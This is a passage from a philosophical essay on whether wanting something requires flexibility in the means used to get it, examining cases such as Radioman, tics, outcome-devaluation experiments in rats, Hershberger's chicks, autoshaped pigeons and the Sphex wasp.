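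Pineda-Oliva finds the example "utterly unconvincing". He doubts that one can really conceive of it. He also objects that if seeing something good in an outcome can motivate a person directly, Lauria does not need to add a separate state of desire between seeing the good and being motivated. The objection about needless complexity is reasonable, but the doubt about conceivability is only an opposing intuition. Lauria supports his own intuition by noting that people would naturally judge Romeo practically irrational, and that doing nothing for Juliet would not be irrational if he no longer wanted anything for her.

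The example does not by itself show that Romeo's disposition is gone rather than masked. Lauria stipulates that it is gone, but with a real patient somebody would have to find out whether it was. Suppose that a drug restores Romeo's general ability to act, and the first thing he does is write to Juliet. Something specific to Juliet must have survived his illness, since the drug contains no information about her. Lauria would say that his desire survived. Pineda-Oliva could say that a disposition survived, and that the illness had kept it from showing itself. They would agree about Romeo's behaviour before and after the drug, but disagree about whether a disposition can outlast serious damage to the system through which it works.

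If Lauria is right, a person can want something without being disposed to try even one means, so flexibility is not necessary for desire as such. A defender of the flexibility criterion could instead make the weaker claim that an agent who acts on a desire would use other means if circumstances changed. Romeo is not a counterexample to this claim, because he does nothing. But the claim depends on the assumption that whenever people act on a desire, they are using some means to an end.

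## What if the thing wanted is the act itself?

A man washes his hands before dinner, always in the same order: left palm, right palm, then each finger from thumb to little finger. One evening the water is off, and his wife offers him a gel that would clean his hands just as well. He turns it down and washes at the neighbours' sink in the usual order. If he wants clean hands, he is rigid about means, because he has passed over an easier way of getting them, but if he wants to wash in that order, he has been quite resourceful, because he found another way to do it when his own water was off.

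His behaviour is the same on both descriptions. An observer can call it flexible or rigid only relative to some goal, because M(B), the set of acts that would achieve the goal if the agent's beliefs B were true, has different members for different goals. For clean hands it includes using the gel. For washing in that order it excludes the gel but still includes going next door. (Some people wash in a fixed order under a compulsion, which raises further questions, but this man is merely particular.)

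A fixed routine may therefore not be a counterexample to the flexibility criterion, because the person may want the routine itself and not the goal we assumed. But wanting a routine for itself also seems to pose a problem for the criterion. An action is *autotelic*, a term that goes back to Aristotle, if the agent does it only for its own sake. Dancing round the kitchen is usually autotelic. A woman who wants to dance, and is dancing, doesn't appear to be using any means to get what she wants, so it is unclear what she could vary.

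### Radioman

The best-known example of an act done for no further purpose comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a "strange functional state" that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He did not want to hear music, the news or anything else.

Philosophers often use Radioman to show that a disposition to act is not enough for desire, but Quinn himself concluded only that the state gave him no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote a passage in which he says he is "not at all sure" whether the state is a desire. He thought it might explain why he turned radios on without making it sensible to do so.

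Graham Oddie goes further in his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017). In his version, a demon has put a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He doesn't enjoy doing it, and he would be just as happy if radios did not exist. He has tried to stop and can't, and Oddie compares him to a person with social anxiety who can't help blushing when she thinks she is the centre of attention. Radioman denies wanting the radios on, and Oddie thinks it would be perverse to insist that he does. Radiowoman behaves the same way, but because a playing radio seems good to her, and she is satisfied when she hears one come on. Oddie holds that she has a desire and Radioman doesn't, which fits his theory that desiring something consists in its appearing good to you.

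Pineda-Oliva, defending the action-based theory, replies that Radioman does want to turn on radios. He thinks the case puzzles people because the act is autotelic, or done for its own sake. When somebody explains an action by citing a desire, we expect a purpose beyond the action and are uneasy if there isn't one. But a person may follow a bird's flight simply because she wants to, not to learn how birds use their wings, and nobody doubts that a desire explains her action.

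He then changes the story to remove the puzzling feature. In the new version, the demon gives the man a disposition to be in noisy surroundings. Whenever he enters a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, or starts singing loudly. We would readily say that he wants noise, even though a demon is responsible for this too.

Pineda-Oliva also has an answer to Radioman's denial, which is that not wanting something is different from wanting not to want it. If a drug addict says she detests taking drugs while she is taking one, she wants the drug and wishes she did not. He would understand Radioman's protest in the same way.

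The noise example changes two things at once. The man now has a purpose beyond the act, and he also has several ways of achieving it. Either change might explain why it is natural to say that he wants something. To separate them, we can imagine a man whose goal is still the act itself but who pursues it flexibly. He spends his Saturdays driving to house clearances, where he talks his way into back bedrooms, carrying spare batteries, to switch on radios that he leaves playing to nobody. It is hard to describe him without saying that he wants to turn on radios. Oddie's Radioman, by contrast, reacts only to radios within reach. His beliefs set off the reaction, as the anxious person's beliefs set off her blush, but they don't help him find a way of doing anything. Some of the reluctance to say that he has a desire may therefore come from his rigidity rather than from the pointlessness of what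 he does.

Inflexibility can't be the only reason to deny that Radioman wants to turn on radios, because Smithies and Weiss make their Radioman flexible and still deny it. They suppose that he would enter a room if he believed there were radios in it, but not if he believed they were wired up with explosives. They argue that a basic desire, one that does not rest on any further belief or desire, always gives a person some reason to act. They add that people have a reason only if it would be rational for them, on reflection, to believe that they have it. When Radioman reflects, he finds nothing to be said for turning on radios, and he can discover his disposition only by watching what he does. He therefore has no reason to turn them on, and so no basic desire to. In their view, he lacks any tendency to feel drawn to the prospect of turning on a radio, or averse to leaving it off.

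A defender of the action-based theory can reject the first step. People often say that somebody wants to do something there is no reason at all to do, which explains the person's behaviour without recommending it. Smithies and Weiss accept that we need some broad notion of a motivational state to explain behaviour, but they don't call every such state a desire. To that extent, the disagreement is about which states should be called desires.

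According to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue that Radioman's acts would be just as bizarre if he believed that turning on radios was good. They are arguing against the view that desires are beliefs about what is good. Oddie also rejects that view, because he thinks that something can appear good to a person who doesn't believe that it is.

Whoever is right, Radioman tests whether a disposition to act is *sufficient* for desire, while the flexibility criterion makes flexibility only a necessary condition. Somebody who clearly wanted to perform an act for its own sake, but showed no flexibility in getting to perform it, would refute the criterion.

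### What can vary when the act is the goal

The case of the man at the house clearances suggests that such a person would be hard to find. Someone who wants to perform an act for its own sake may still have to bring about the conditions that make it possible. If the radio is upstairs, he climbs the stairs, and if a sofa is in the way, he moves it. The woman following the bird turns her head, steps round a tree, or borrows a pair of binoculars. When the goal is to perform an act A, the members of M(B) are courses of action that all include A but can differ in everything that leads up to it.

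The act itself can also vary. A person can turn on a radio by pressing a button, turning a knob, or using his elbow if his hands are full. Whether he could also ask a friend to do it depends on what he wants. If a friend turns it on first, a man who wanted the radio to be playing has what he wanted, but a man who wanted to turn it on himself has missed his chance, and might even switch it off so that he can switch it on again. Quinn's description allows either reading, since he says both that he is disposed to turn on radios and that he tries to get them turned on.

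Radioman might also wait to act, perhaps until his host has left the room. Waiting, like Ada's pressing her button more often on hot days, is not a different means, but it shows that his other wants can delay the act, which they can't do with a knee jerk.

Simpler acts leave less room for variation. Someone who wants to crook her finger just for the sake of it normally doesn't have to do anything else first. But if her hand were trapped under a sleeping cat, she would have to ease it out, and if she would do that in order to crook her finger, she meets the criterion on its counterfactual reading. So the criterion needs no exemption for wanting an act for its own sake.

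A very detailed description of the goal causes more trouble. Suppose we say that she wants to crook her finger immediately, under this cat, without moving anything else. M(B) now has one member, so no other action could count as a way of getting what she wants. A sufficiently detailed description can keep any behaviour from counting as rigid.

### Tics

Oddie calls Radioman's disposition a "tic", meaning a movement that a person makes without wanting to. Actual tics are brief, repeated movements or sounds, such as a blink, a jerk of the head or a grunt, and they are the defining feature of Tourette syndrome and related disorders. Most people with these disorders have premonitory urges, uncomfortable bodily sensations that often build up before a tic and go away after it. In *Premonitory urge in tic disorders*, Wohlgemuth, Watson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 155 studies and found that many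 people experience their tics as voluntary responses to these urges.

A man with such an urge might jerk his head because he wants to jerk it, which would make him a real-life Radioman, or he might do it only as a means of stopping the sensation.

Most of what people say about their urges favours the second description. In a 1992 study by Cohen and Leckman, nearly 60% of participants reported that their urges distressed them more than their tics. In a study of 291 adults, 61% described their urges as feelings of tension, 45% as pressure, 40% as energy that needed releasing, and 29% as an itch. People want to be rid of these feelings, none of which is a desire to make a particular movement. But the wording offered may affect the answers. When 14 adults chose from a list of 14 qualities, all of them chose "inner urge" and 64% chose "urge to move".

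In *Convergent Validity of the PUTS*, 22 adults continuously rated their urge to tic from 0 to 100 for five minutes while ticcing freely. Wohlgemuth and colleagues conclude that urges and tics are closely linked in time, although people with stronger urges do not consistently have more severe tics. The link in time fits the idea that people tic to get relief, but it would also fit if the brain's preparation for a tic produced the urge as a side effect. The reviewers regard the mechanism as unclear.

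An experiment by Capriotti and colleagues, summarised in *Tourette Syndrome research highlights 2014*, bears more directly on relief. Thirteen children and adolescents rated their urges under three conditions. In one they ticced freely, in another they earned rewards for holding back, and in the third they earned the same kind of reward but could start ten-second breaks in which they were free to tic. They ticced much less when rewarded for suppression, and more again during the breaks. Their urges were stronger during suppression than when they ticced freely, and weakened from the start to the end of a break. The summary presents these results as support for the hypothesis that negative reinforcement, in which behaviour persists because it removes something unpleasant, maintains the urges.

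The group was small. A break allowed the tic but also ended the effort of holding it back, so some of the relief may have come from no longer making that effort. For the same reason, it is unclear what the breaks show about flexibility. A participant who started a break in order to tic, rather than just to rest, was doing something else to make the tic possible, just as the man at the house clearances does when he carries batteries.

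People's ability to hold back their tics does not seem to depend simply on how strong their urges are. The standard questionnaire includes a statement about being able to stop one's tics for a short time, and several studies have found that agreement with it correlates poorly with answers about urges. Matsuda, Nonaka and colleagues (2020), in *Premonitory Awareness Facilitates Tic Suppression*, conclude that awareness of the urge makes tics easier to suppress. Both findings could be right if noticing an urge, strong or weak, gives people a warning.

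Therapists also try to replace tics. One treatment teaches patients a competing response, which they use to prevent a tic until the urge is too weak to cause it. If this works as intended, a person who wants relief gains a second way to get it, like the visitor who learned of a shortcut to her hotel. But if the person wanted the jerk itself, the competing response would only stop them from doing what they want.

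In another treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients practise resisting their tics while they feel the urges. In *Working Mechanisms of Exposure and Response Prevention*, patients rated up to seven urges from 0 to 4 at the start of each of ten hour-long sessions and six more times during each session. The study found no evidence that patients got used to their urges within a session. A single urge might still fade between two ratings, so this does not show that the competing response fails. But if waiting brings little relief in an hour, the tic may be the only quick relief available, and the person who tics is in much the same position as the prisoner with one button.

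The relief description fits young children less well, because awareness of urges seems to develop several years after tics begin. When researchers asked 1,032 people with tic disorders directly about urges, 46.7% of those under ten reported having them, compared with 79.7% of those aged twelve and over. A study of 656 children that used the questionnaire found urges in 81% of those aged seven or younger, so the method of asking evidently matters a great deal. Perhaps young children have urges but don't recognise them until someone offers a description. If they have none, their tics begin as movements without a purpose, and they may later make the same movements for relief.

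One way to tell whether a person with tics wants the movement or relief from the urge is to ask whether they would be content to lose the urge without performing the tic. Someone who would gladly take a pill that removed the tension wants the movement only for the relief it brings. This is probably true of most people who find their urges worse than their tics, which makes tics a poor example of an act wanted for its own sake. They are closer to a single-option case, in which the agent wants relief and has one reliable way to get it.

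### When redescription is too easy

Every movement achieves the goal of making that movement. So a defender of the criterion can answer any example of rigid behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to do exactly that. On this view, the man who flicks a dead light switch wants to flick it. But the woman who stutters also wants to stutter, since she is disposed to do it and presumably believes that stuttering is a way of stuttering. Philosophers added beliefs to the theory to avoid this result.

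Pineda-Oliva faces a version of this problem. He denies that his childhood habit of pacing when the phone rang was a desire, because it was so rigid. But he counts Radioman as having a desire, even though Radioman always does the same thing at the sight of a silent radio. In a footnote he concedes that habits may have goals, "albeit action-specific ones", and leaves the question for another paper. If habits do have such goals, they can't be what distinguishes Radioman from Pineda-Oliva as a boy. A better test is whether each would take steps to perform the act, and the boy would hardly have asked a friend to ring so that he could pace.

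Claims that an agent wants an act for its own sake must meet the same standard as claims about masks. They need evidence beyond the fact that the agent keeps performing the act, and it must be possible for that evidence to count against the claim.

Preparatory steps are the best evidence that someone wants to perform an act, because they are flexible behaviour. The man who went next door to wash took such a step, but the woman who stutters does nothing to bring about her stutter and may choose her words to avoid it. Preparation also helps distinguish not wanting from wanting not to want. If Radioman crosses the street to avoid the electrical shop and never makes an effort to reach a radio, all his flexible behaviour serves to avoid the act, and we should accept his denial. If he complains about his condition while searching the attic for another radio, Pineda-Oliva's interpretation is more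 plausible. People in conflict may do both. An act as easy as blinking rarely needs preparation, so we can infer little about many tics from a lack of it.

Frustration and relief are weaker evidence of wanting. The man washing his hands may be upset if someone interrupts him and feel better once he has finished. But holding back a sneeze is unpleasant too, and a person who sneezes during a concert feels better without having wanted to sneeze. Smithies and Weiss make the related point that the urge to vomit can be irresistible without making vomiting seem at all attractive. Relief shows that something unpleasant has ended, so at most it supports a desire for that thing to end. Radiowoman's satisfaction when the radio comes on is better evidence that she wanted it on, since nothing was troubling her beforehand.

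People's reports can specify a goal more finely than any of this. Only the man himself may be able to tell us whether he wants to wash in that order or merely dislikes changing his routine. But Oddie takes Radioman's denial at face value, while Pineda-Oliva reinterprets it, and if theorists may reinterpret every denial, a report can never be evidence that someone lacks a desire. Some people are also poorly placed to know what they want. A Radioman who learns of his disposition only by watching himself has no better evidence than his neighbours do. Young children's reports may be unreliable too. Four of the seven studies that compared age groups found that young children's answers to the tic questionnaire were not very consistent with one another.

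Sometimes we have none of these kinds of evidence. A woman drums her fingers on the desk while she reads, always in the same pattern. She does nothing to prepare for it, doesn't mind stopping, feels no relief, and says when asked that she hadn't noticed she was doing it. We have no reason to think she wanted to drum for its own sake, and under the criterion we can treat her drumming like a stutter.

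The man at the house clearances is harder to judge if we add that he feels nothing before, during or after turning on a radio. He still prepares with great ingenuity and flexibility. Pineda-Oliva would say that he wants to turn on radios, but Smithies and Weiss would say that he does not, and watching him for longer would not settle the matter.

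## How can we tell whether an animal with a rigid routine wants the result?

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. After some weeks the rat presses quickly and always in the same way. It may press because it wants a pellet and has learned that pressing brings one, much as Ada pressed her button for water. Or the sight of the lever may set off a press, as the light did with Ben. The pressing looks the same either way, and the rat can't tell us which explanation is right.

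One difficulty is that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior*. If a rat stops pressing a lever for pellets, it may no longer want pellets, or it may have found out that the lever no longer works. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and Cecilia Heyes deal with this by changing one thing at a time, either what the act brings or what the result is worth to the animal.

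### Changing the effect or spoiling the reward

To find out whether an act depends on its effect, experimenters change the effect and leave the reward as attractive as before. They might let pellets drop just as often whether or not the rat presses. A rat that presses for the sake of the pellets should then press less. On a harsher test, the *omission schedule*, each press cancels a pellet that would otherwise have come, so the rat eats only if it holds back. A rat that keeps pressing under these conditions may not be pressing for pellets. But it may also be slow to give up its long-confirmed belief that pressing brings pellets, so continued pressing for a session or two proves little.

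Researchers test whether the act depends on the value of its result by making the reward less valuable to the animal, a method called outcome devaluation. One common version has three steps.

1. The rat learns to press a lever for pellets.
2. The experimenters let it eat pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Rats in a comparison group get the same pellets and the same injections, but too far apart for the rats to connect them.
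3. The rat gets the lever back and the experimenters count its presses. No pellets arrive during this test.

The last step must be run without pellets. If pellets arrived, even a rat like Ben would soon press less, because something disgusting would follow each press and discourage the next. Without them, both groups can learn only that pressing no longer brings pellets, and they can learn it equally well. So if the rats that were ill press less than the comparison group, they must be combining two things they learned on different occasions, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now nasty. The float valve in a cistern also stops when the cistern is full, but it can't combine separately learned facts.

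Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment with hungry rats and sugar pellets in 1981. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats that fell ill after eating pellets came to eat fewer than the comparison group over several pairings. When they got the lever back, but no pellets, they also pressed it less.

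Heyes and Dickinson argue that only evidence like this justifies explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They first made the argument in 1990 and defended it against Allen and Bekoff in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They worry that people are too ready to explain behaviour by wanting, and are tempted to do so even when a sunflower turns towards the light, so researchers need to be able to say when such an explanation is unacceptable. Their standard is stricter than the flexibility criterion in one respect, because a rat that would try several ways of getting food might still fail their tests on the one act they examine, but looser in another, because a rat can pass by pressing the lever less, without ever using a different means.

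### How the value test can mislead

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how much it matters to withhold the reward. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to earn a drink of water by pulling a chain and pressing a lever in a set order, with half pulling first and half pressing first. They then worked for sugar solution for half an hour. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later. The two groups had worked at similar rates during the sugar session. The rats injected immediately made 5.8 first acts and 6.9 second acts a minute, and the others made 5.5 and 6.5.

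The next day, when no reward was available, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second act less often than the other group, but the first act about as often. Two days later, the rats could earn sugar again. Both groups started at similar rates, and then the rats with the immediate injection quickly cut down on both acts. From this rewarded session alone, the researchers would have concluded that the two acts depended equally on the value of the sugar.

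A second experiment gives a better explanation of the first act than habit. This time every rat had its injection immediately after the sugar session. Then, before a test with no reward, half of them tasted sugar again and half had water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first act but did not affect the second. Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*: an animal may have to taste a food again after the illness before it learns that it no longer likes it. Until then, it acts sensibly on out-of-date information, like Janet walking to a shop that closed last year.

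Heyes and Dickinson mention a similar mistake. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that a rat that has become thirsty instead of hungry changes how hard it works for sugar solution only if it has previously tasted both sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would see no change in a rat without that experience and wrongly conclude that it was not working to get the sugar.

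The second act could mislead in the opposite direction. It declined without any new taste of sugar, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that a Pavlovian process influences acts close to the delivery of a reward, with cues linked to the reward attracting the animal or losing their attraction. If so, a rat may do less beside the food tray because the place has lost its appeal, even if the rat has no idea what its act brings. Robert Rescorla's results from the early 1990s also suggest that acts close to a reward can decline without a second taste. His rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. After illness had followed one of these rewards, they did less of the act that had earned it. Both acts came directly before the reward, because the rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach it.

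### What long training does

Adams reported in 1982 that longer training could make rats' pressing insensitive to devaluation, and several later experiments, some of them by Dickinson and Balleine, found the same. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) gives the standard description of this change, in which a rat's performance is goal-directed after limited training, but overtraining on the same routine produces habits that no longer depend on the goal.

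How much training this takes, and whether it happens at all, seems to depend on how the rat earns its food. On a *ratio schedule*, a pellet comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets pellets twice as fast. On an *interval schedule*, a press earns a pellet only once a certain time has passed, so above a modest rate, pressing faster brings hardly any more food. Dickinson proposes that habits form when an animal experiences little correlation between how fast it works and how much it gets. If so, interval schedules should be much better than ratio schedules at producing habits.

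Recent evidence from ratio schedules fits his explanation. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues tested the idea that goal-directed control grows stronger with time. In their rats it did appear to grow with overtraining, whether the number of presses required was fixed or random. But interval schedules don't reliably produce habits. Corbit, Chieng and Balleine (2014) found that rats on such a schedule were still goal-directed after 16 sessions. The type of action may matter too, since overtrained rats have kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward while pulling a chain less. Practice can also make a sequence of actions fast and smooth without cutting its link to the reward, so a polished routine is not necessarily a habit in this sense.

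Suppose an overtrained rat keeps pressing for pellets that have become disgusting to it. We can tell it doesn't want them because it leaves them alone when it gets the chance to eat them, which is a measure of wanting separate from the pressing. The rat may still have wanted pellets before the experimenters spoiled them. A hungry rat that eats every pellet it earns wants them, even if the desire no longer explains why it presses. These rats don't refute the flexibility criterion, because a counterexample would need a desire and a rigid act that serves it, and the overtrained rat's pressing doesn't depend on its desire.

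### Chicks that chase their food away

A better candidate for a counterexample is an animal that is obviously pursuing food but can't change how it pursues it. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes an apparatus that put chicks in this position. Hershberger trained 40 young cockerels to eat from a small cup and then tested them, hungry, in a narrow alley, where a mechanism moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 of them, and half as far as the chick for the 20 controls.

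Let *g* be the gap between chick and cup at the start, and *x* the distance the chick has walked towards the cup. For the controls, the cup moves *x*/2 in the same direction as the chick, so the gap becomes *g* − *x*/2 and the chick reaches the cup by walking twice the normal distance. For the other chicks, the cup moves 2*x* in the same direction, so the gap becomes *g* + *x* and grows with every step forward. These chicks can close the gap only by walking away from the cup, which makes *x* negative, and the cup catches up with them after they have walked a distance *g*.

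Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved. For the other half, the walls and everything else the chick could see moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moves half as far as the chick | Cup moves twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| All the visible surroundings | 94% | 22% |

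The controls' surroundings also moved, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the difference. The chicks were able to walk to food, since all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials when Hershberger switched the mechanism off at the end. Yet half of the chicks in the worst condition had never progressed beyond the easiest starting position, 7.6 cm from the cup. Some chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell.

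Hershberger explains the failure with William Powers's theory that an organism controls what it perceives rather than its movements. The chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see, roughly as a thermostat reduces the difference between the actual and the chosen temperature. In the reversed alley the same mechanism increases the difference, so the chick runs harder in the wrong direction. In Hershberger's view, the chick can choose what to approach but can't choose the muscle movements needed to get there.

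On this reading the chick wants the food but lacks control over the means. Heyes and Dickinson take the chick's approach as evidence that its action is not goal-directed, because the approach does not adjust to its actual effects. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that the chicks might keep believing that approach leads to food, because food came on about 30% of trials. This would preserve a rational explanation of the chase, since an animal that acts on a false belief is still acting on a belief and a desire.

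### Pigeons that peck their food away

Heyes and Dickinson answer this question with data from a single pigeon. A small light regularly came on just before food arrived, and the pigeon began to peck at the light, although it didn't have to peck to be fed. The experimenters then introduced an omission schedule, in which pecking at the light cancelled the food.

The pigeon's pecking went in cycles. At first it pecked on every trial and got no food. Because the light now came on without food, it stopped signalling food, and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, so the light became a signal again and the pigeon went back to pecking. The record shows two full cycles over 40 trials, and according to Heyes and Dickinson the pattern can go on indefinitely. If the pigeon were working out from experience which behaviour gets it fed, a run of meals it got by not pecking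 should make it peck less, but the meals made it start pecking again.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a persistent false belief explains the pecking. It is less clear how far it applies to Hershberger's chicks, which did not follow the pigeon's cycle. The chicks for whom only the cup moved improved at first and then got worse, and Hershberger's explanation is that they learned too well. A piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where chick and cup would meet. A chick would learn to walk to the tape, turn and eat, but with practice it began to turn too soon, and then it would chase the cup back down the alley.

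Two other experiments suggest that birds peck at a light because of what it signals. In *The role of primary reinforcement and overt movements in autoshaping* (Browne, 1976), pigeons watched a light come on before grain that they couldn't reach because a transparent shield covered it. They rarely pecked. When Browne removed the shield, they pecked at the light sooner and more often than pigeons for which light and grain had been unrelated. They had apparently learned something about the light without having been fed for any response to it. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978), chicks were raised by force-feeding, so they never walked up to food or picked it up. On omission training, they still approached a lit key and made feeding or drinking movements at it if the light was paired with food or water, but not if it was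 paired with sand.

This behaviour depends a good deal on the kind of reward but very little on the consequences of the act. An animal can respond to the prospect of something it needs and be unable to learn that its response is keeping the reward away.

If behaviour doesn't serve a desire rationally, how can we tell that the desire is behind it? Heyes and Dickinson put this fair question to anyone who says that the pigeon or the chick still wants food. We can look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. A driver learning to reverse with a trailer has to turn the wheel right to send the trailer left, and for the first half hour he turns it the wrong way and makes things worse. We can still tell that he wants to park the trailer, because he gets out to look, tries again from further back, and asks his wife to wave him in. There is a little evidence of this sort for the chicks. They ate when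 they reached the cup, and nearly all of those in the easier reversed condition reached it at least once from the farthest starting point, which required walking away from the food.

The most interesting chick was one Hershberger calls No. 3. It was in the hardest condition, in which everything it could see moved with it, yet it succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways in the alley with its neck stretched up, apparently looking at the wall above the cup, and sidestepped until the glitter tape was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. Hershberger thinks the hardest part for this chick was not looking at the food. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like every other chick, but it soon stopped chasing and went back to sidestepping.

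If that is right, the sight of food interferes with a bird's ability to get it, much as boron rods interfere with the chain reaction in a uranium pile. For No. 3, the sight of the cup seems to be a real mask, because the chick chased the cup when looking at it but used another method, which nobody had taught it, when looking elsewhere. But one chick out of ten is weak evidence about chicks in general. Half of the others in its group never found a way round the problem, so a defender of the flexibility criterion has to appeal to how those chicks behave in ordinary surroundings.

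The pigeon's record gives no evidence that it wants to peck the light for its own sake, because it merely pecked when the light came on and did nothing to make pecking possible.

### The wasp that checks its burrow

Innate routines raise the same question, but training doesn't explain them. The most famous example in philosophy is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, leaves it at the mouth of her burrow, goes in for what looks like an inspection, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she did this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in.

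Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over 30 years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to an experiment that the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after two or three repetitions. At a third site, the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre, who thought that God had created each species with its instincts, treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as the exception.

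Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which he listed among his references. According to the same paragraph of that book, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a different result with an American *Sphex*. Wooldridge left out both this result and Fabre's name, so his readers in computing and philosophy had no easy way to check the story. Later researchers meanwhile repeated the test, including the ethologists Baerends and Teschner, and Jane Brockmann in a five-year field study.

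| Who moved the prey | Which wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex*, several colonies | One wasp repeated the routine 40 times; wasps in another colony stopped after two or three |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Repeated it four, four and seven times on different days, then went straight in |
| Baerends, 1941 | An *Ammophila* species, which hunts caterpillars | Repeated it up to 20 times, then broke off |
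| Teschner, 1959 | A second *Ammophila* species | Repeated it three or four times at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated it on all 15 trials, 10 broke out, 5 gave up the search, 4 stopped for other reasons |

Brockmann's figures are the most informative because she tested many wasps in the same way. They don't support the claim that all *Sphex* wasps are stuck in the routine, but 12 out of 31 never broke it. Keijzer thinks the simple version of the story survives partly because people on both sides of the argument over whether minds are machines find it useful.

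Teschner also noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and take hold of the prey, which the story leaves out. These wasps need the visit in order to turn, and to skip it they have to learn to turn at the entrance. Such a wasp resembles the prisoner with one button more than a machine with a stuck switch. Another of his wasps had her burrow on a steep sandy slope, where the caterpillar kept sliding off before she could grab it. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the opening and held it with her legs while she turned.

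A wasp that repeats the inspection every time can still vary how she fetches her prey. Brockmann put the prey at different distances and in different directions from the nest, and the wasps had to find it and bring it back each time. This is persistence in Tugby's sense, since the wasp compensates for a disturbance. But she keeps the steps in the same order, going into the nest before she brings the cricket in. Calling her behaviour as a whole flexible or rigid would therefore hide one of these facts.

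Brockmann regards the wasp's repeated inspections of her burrow as almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Heyes and Dickinson would not accept this as evidence that the wasp herself wants a burrow stocked with food. Natural selection can make an unthinking routine fit an animal's normal surroundings so well that it looks reasoned, which is why they insist on testing animals in unnatural ones. Although the slope is natural, the wasp's new grip is better evidence of a goal than the usefulness of her inspections, because she changed her grip in response to her own failures. It is still unclear whether she wanted a stocked burrow or only wanted to get this caterpillar through this hole.

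### The goose and the missing egg

The greylag goose has a simpler routine for retrieving an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from rolling away. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the behaviour in 1938. If someone takes the egg away once she has started, she usually still draws her bill all the way back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop because there is no egg to steady.

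The goose's movement has one part that runs to its end once it has begun and another that keeps adjusting to where the egg is. We can learn little about what the goose wants from the first part. A tennis player who misses the ball also completes her swing, because she committed to the stroke before she could know it would fail, and she certainly wanted to hit the ball. But if she kept swinging with no ball there, we would begin to doubt that she wanted to hit it. Similarly, we can learn more from what the goose does after pulling without the egg, such as whether she looks for it or starts again with one she can see.

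Russell describes a check of this kind on a beetle turned on its back. If one gives the beetle something to cling to, it stops struggling, although it has not yet righted itself by its own efforts. If the struggle simply had to run its course, the help would have made no difference. One could try something similar with the goose by putting the egg back in the nest while her neck is still stretched out. If she finished the pull anyway, she would show the same lack of control as when the egg disappears, and we would be no closer to knowing whether she had wanted it back.

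### Wanting, knowing how, and controlling the movement

Most of the evidence that an animal wants something comes from outside devaluation tests. The animal eats the food when it reaches it, refuses it after being made ill by it, and does various things to get it. Devaluation tests show whether a particular act depends on that wanting. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the pellets are devalued may still want other food badly, and may have wanted the pellets until then.

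Tests of causation bear on whether the animal knows how to get what it wants. The pigeon on the omission schedule stops pecking because the light no longer signals food, so its stopping does not show that it has learned what its pecks were doing. Only a pigeon that kept its distance when food began to follow the light again would show that it had learned to hold back. This kind of knowledge can also be partial. Chick No. 3 learned a way to reach the cup but never learned to approach it while looking at it.

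Interrupting a routine mostly provides evidence about how the animal controls its movements, such as which steps happen only if the previous step succeeds and which continue regardless. People make both kinds of movement to get things they want very much, so finishing a useless movement doesn't show that an animal wants nothing.

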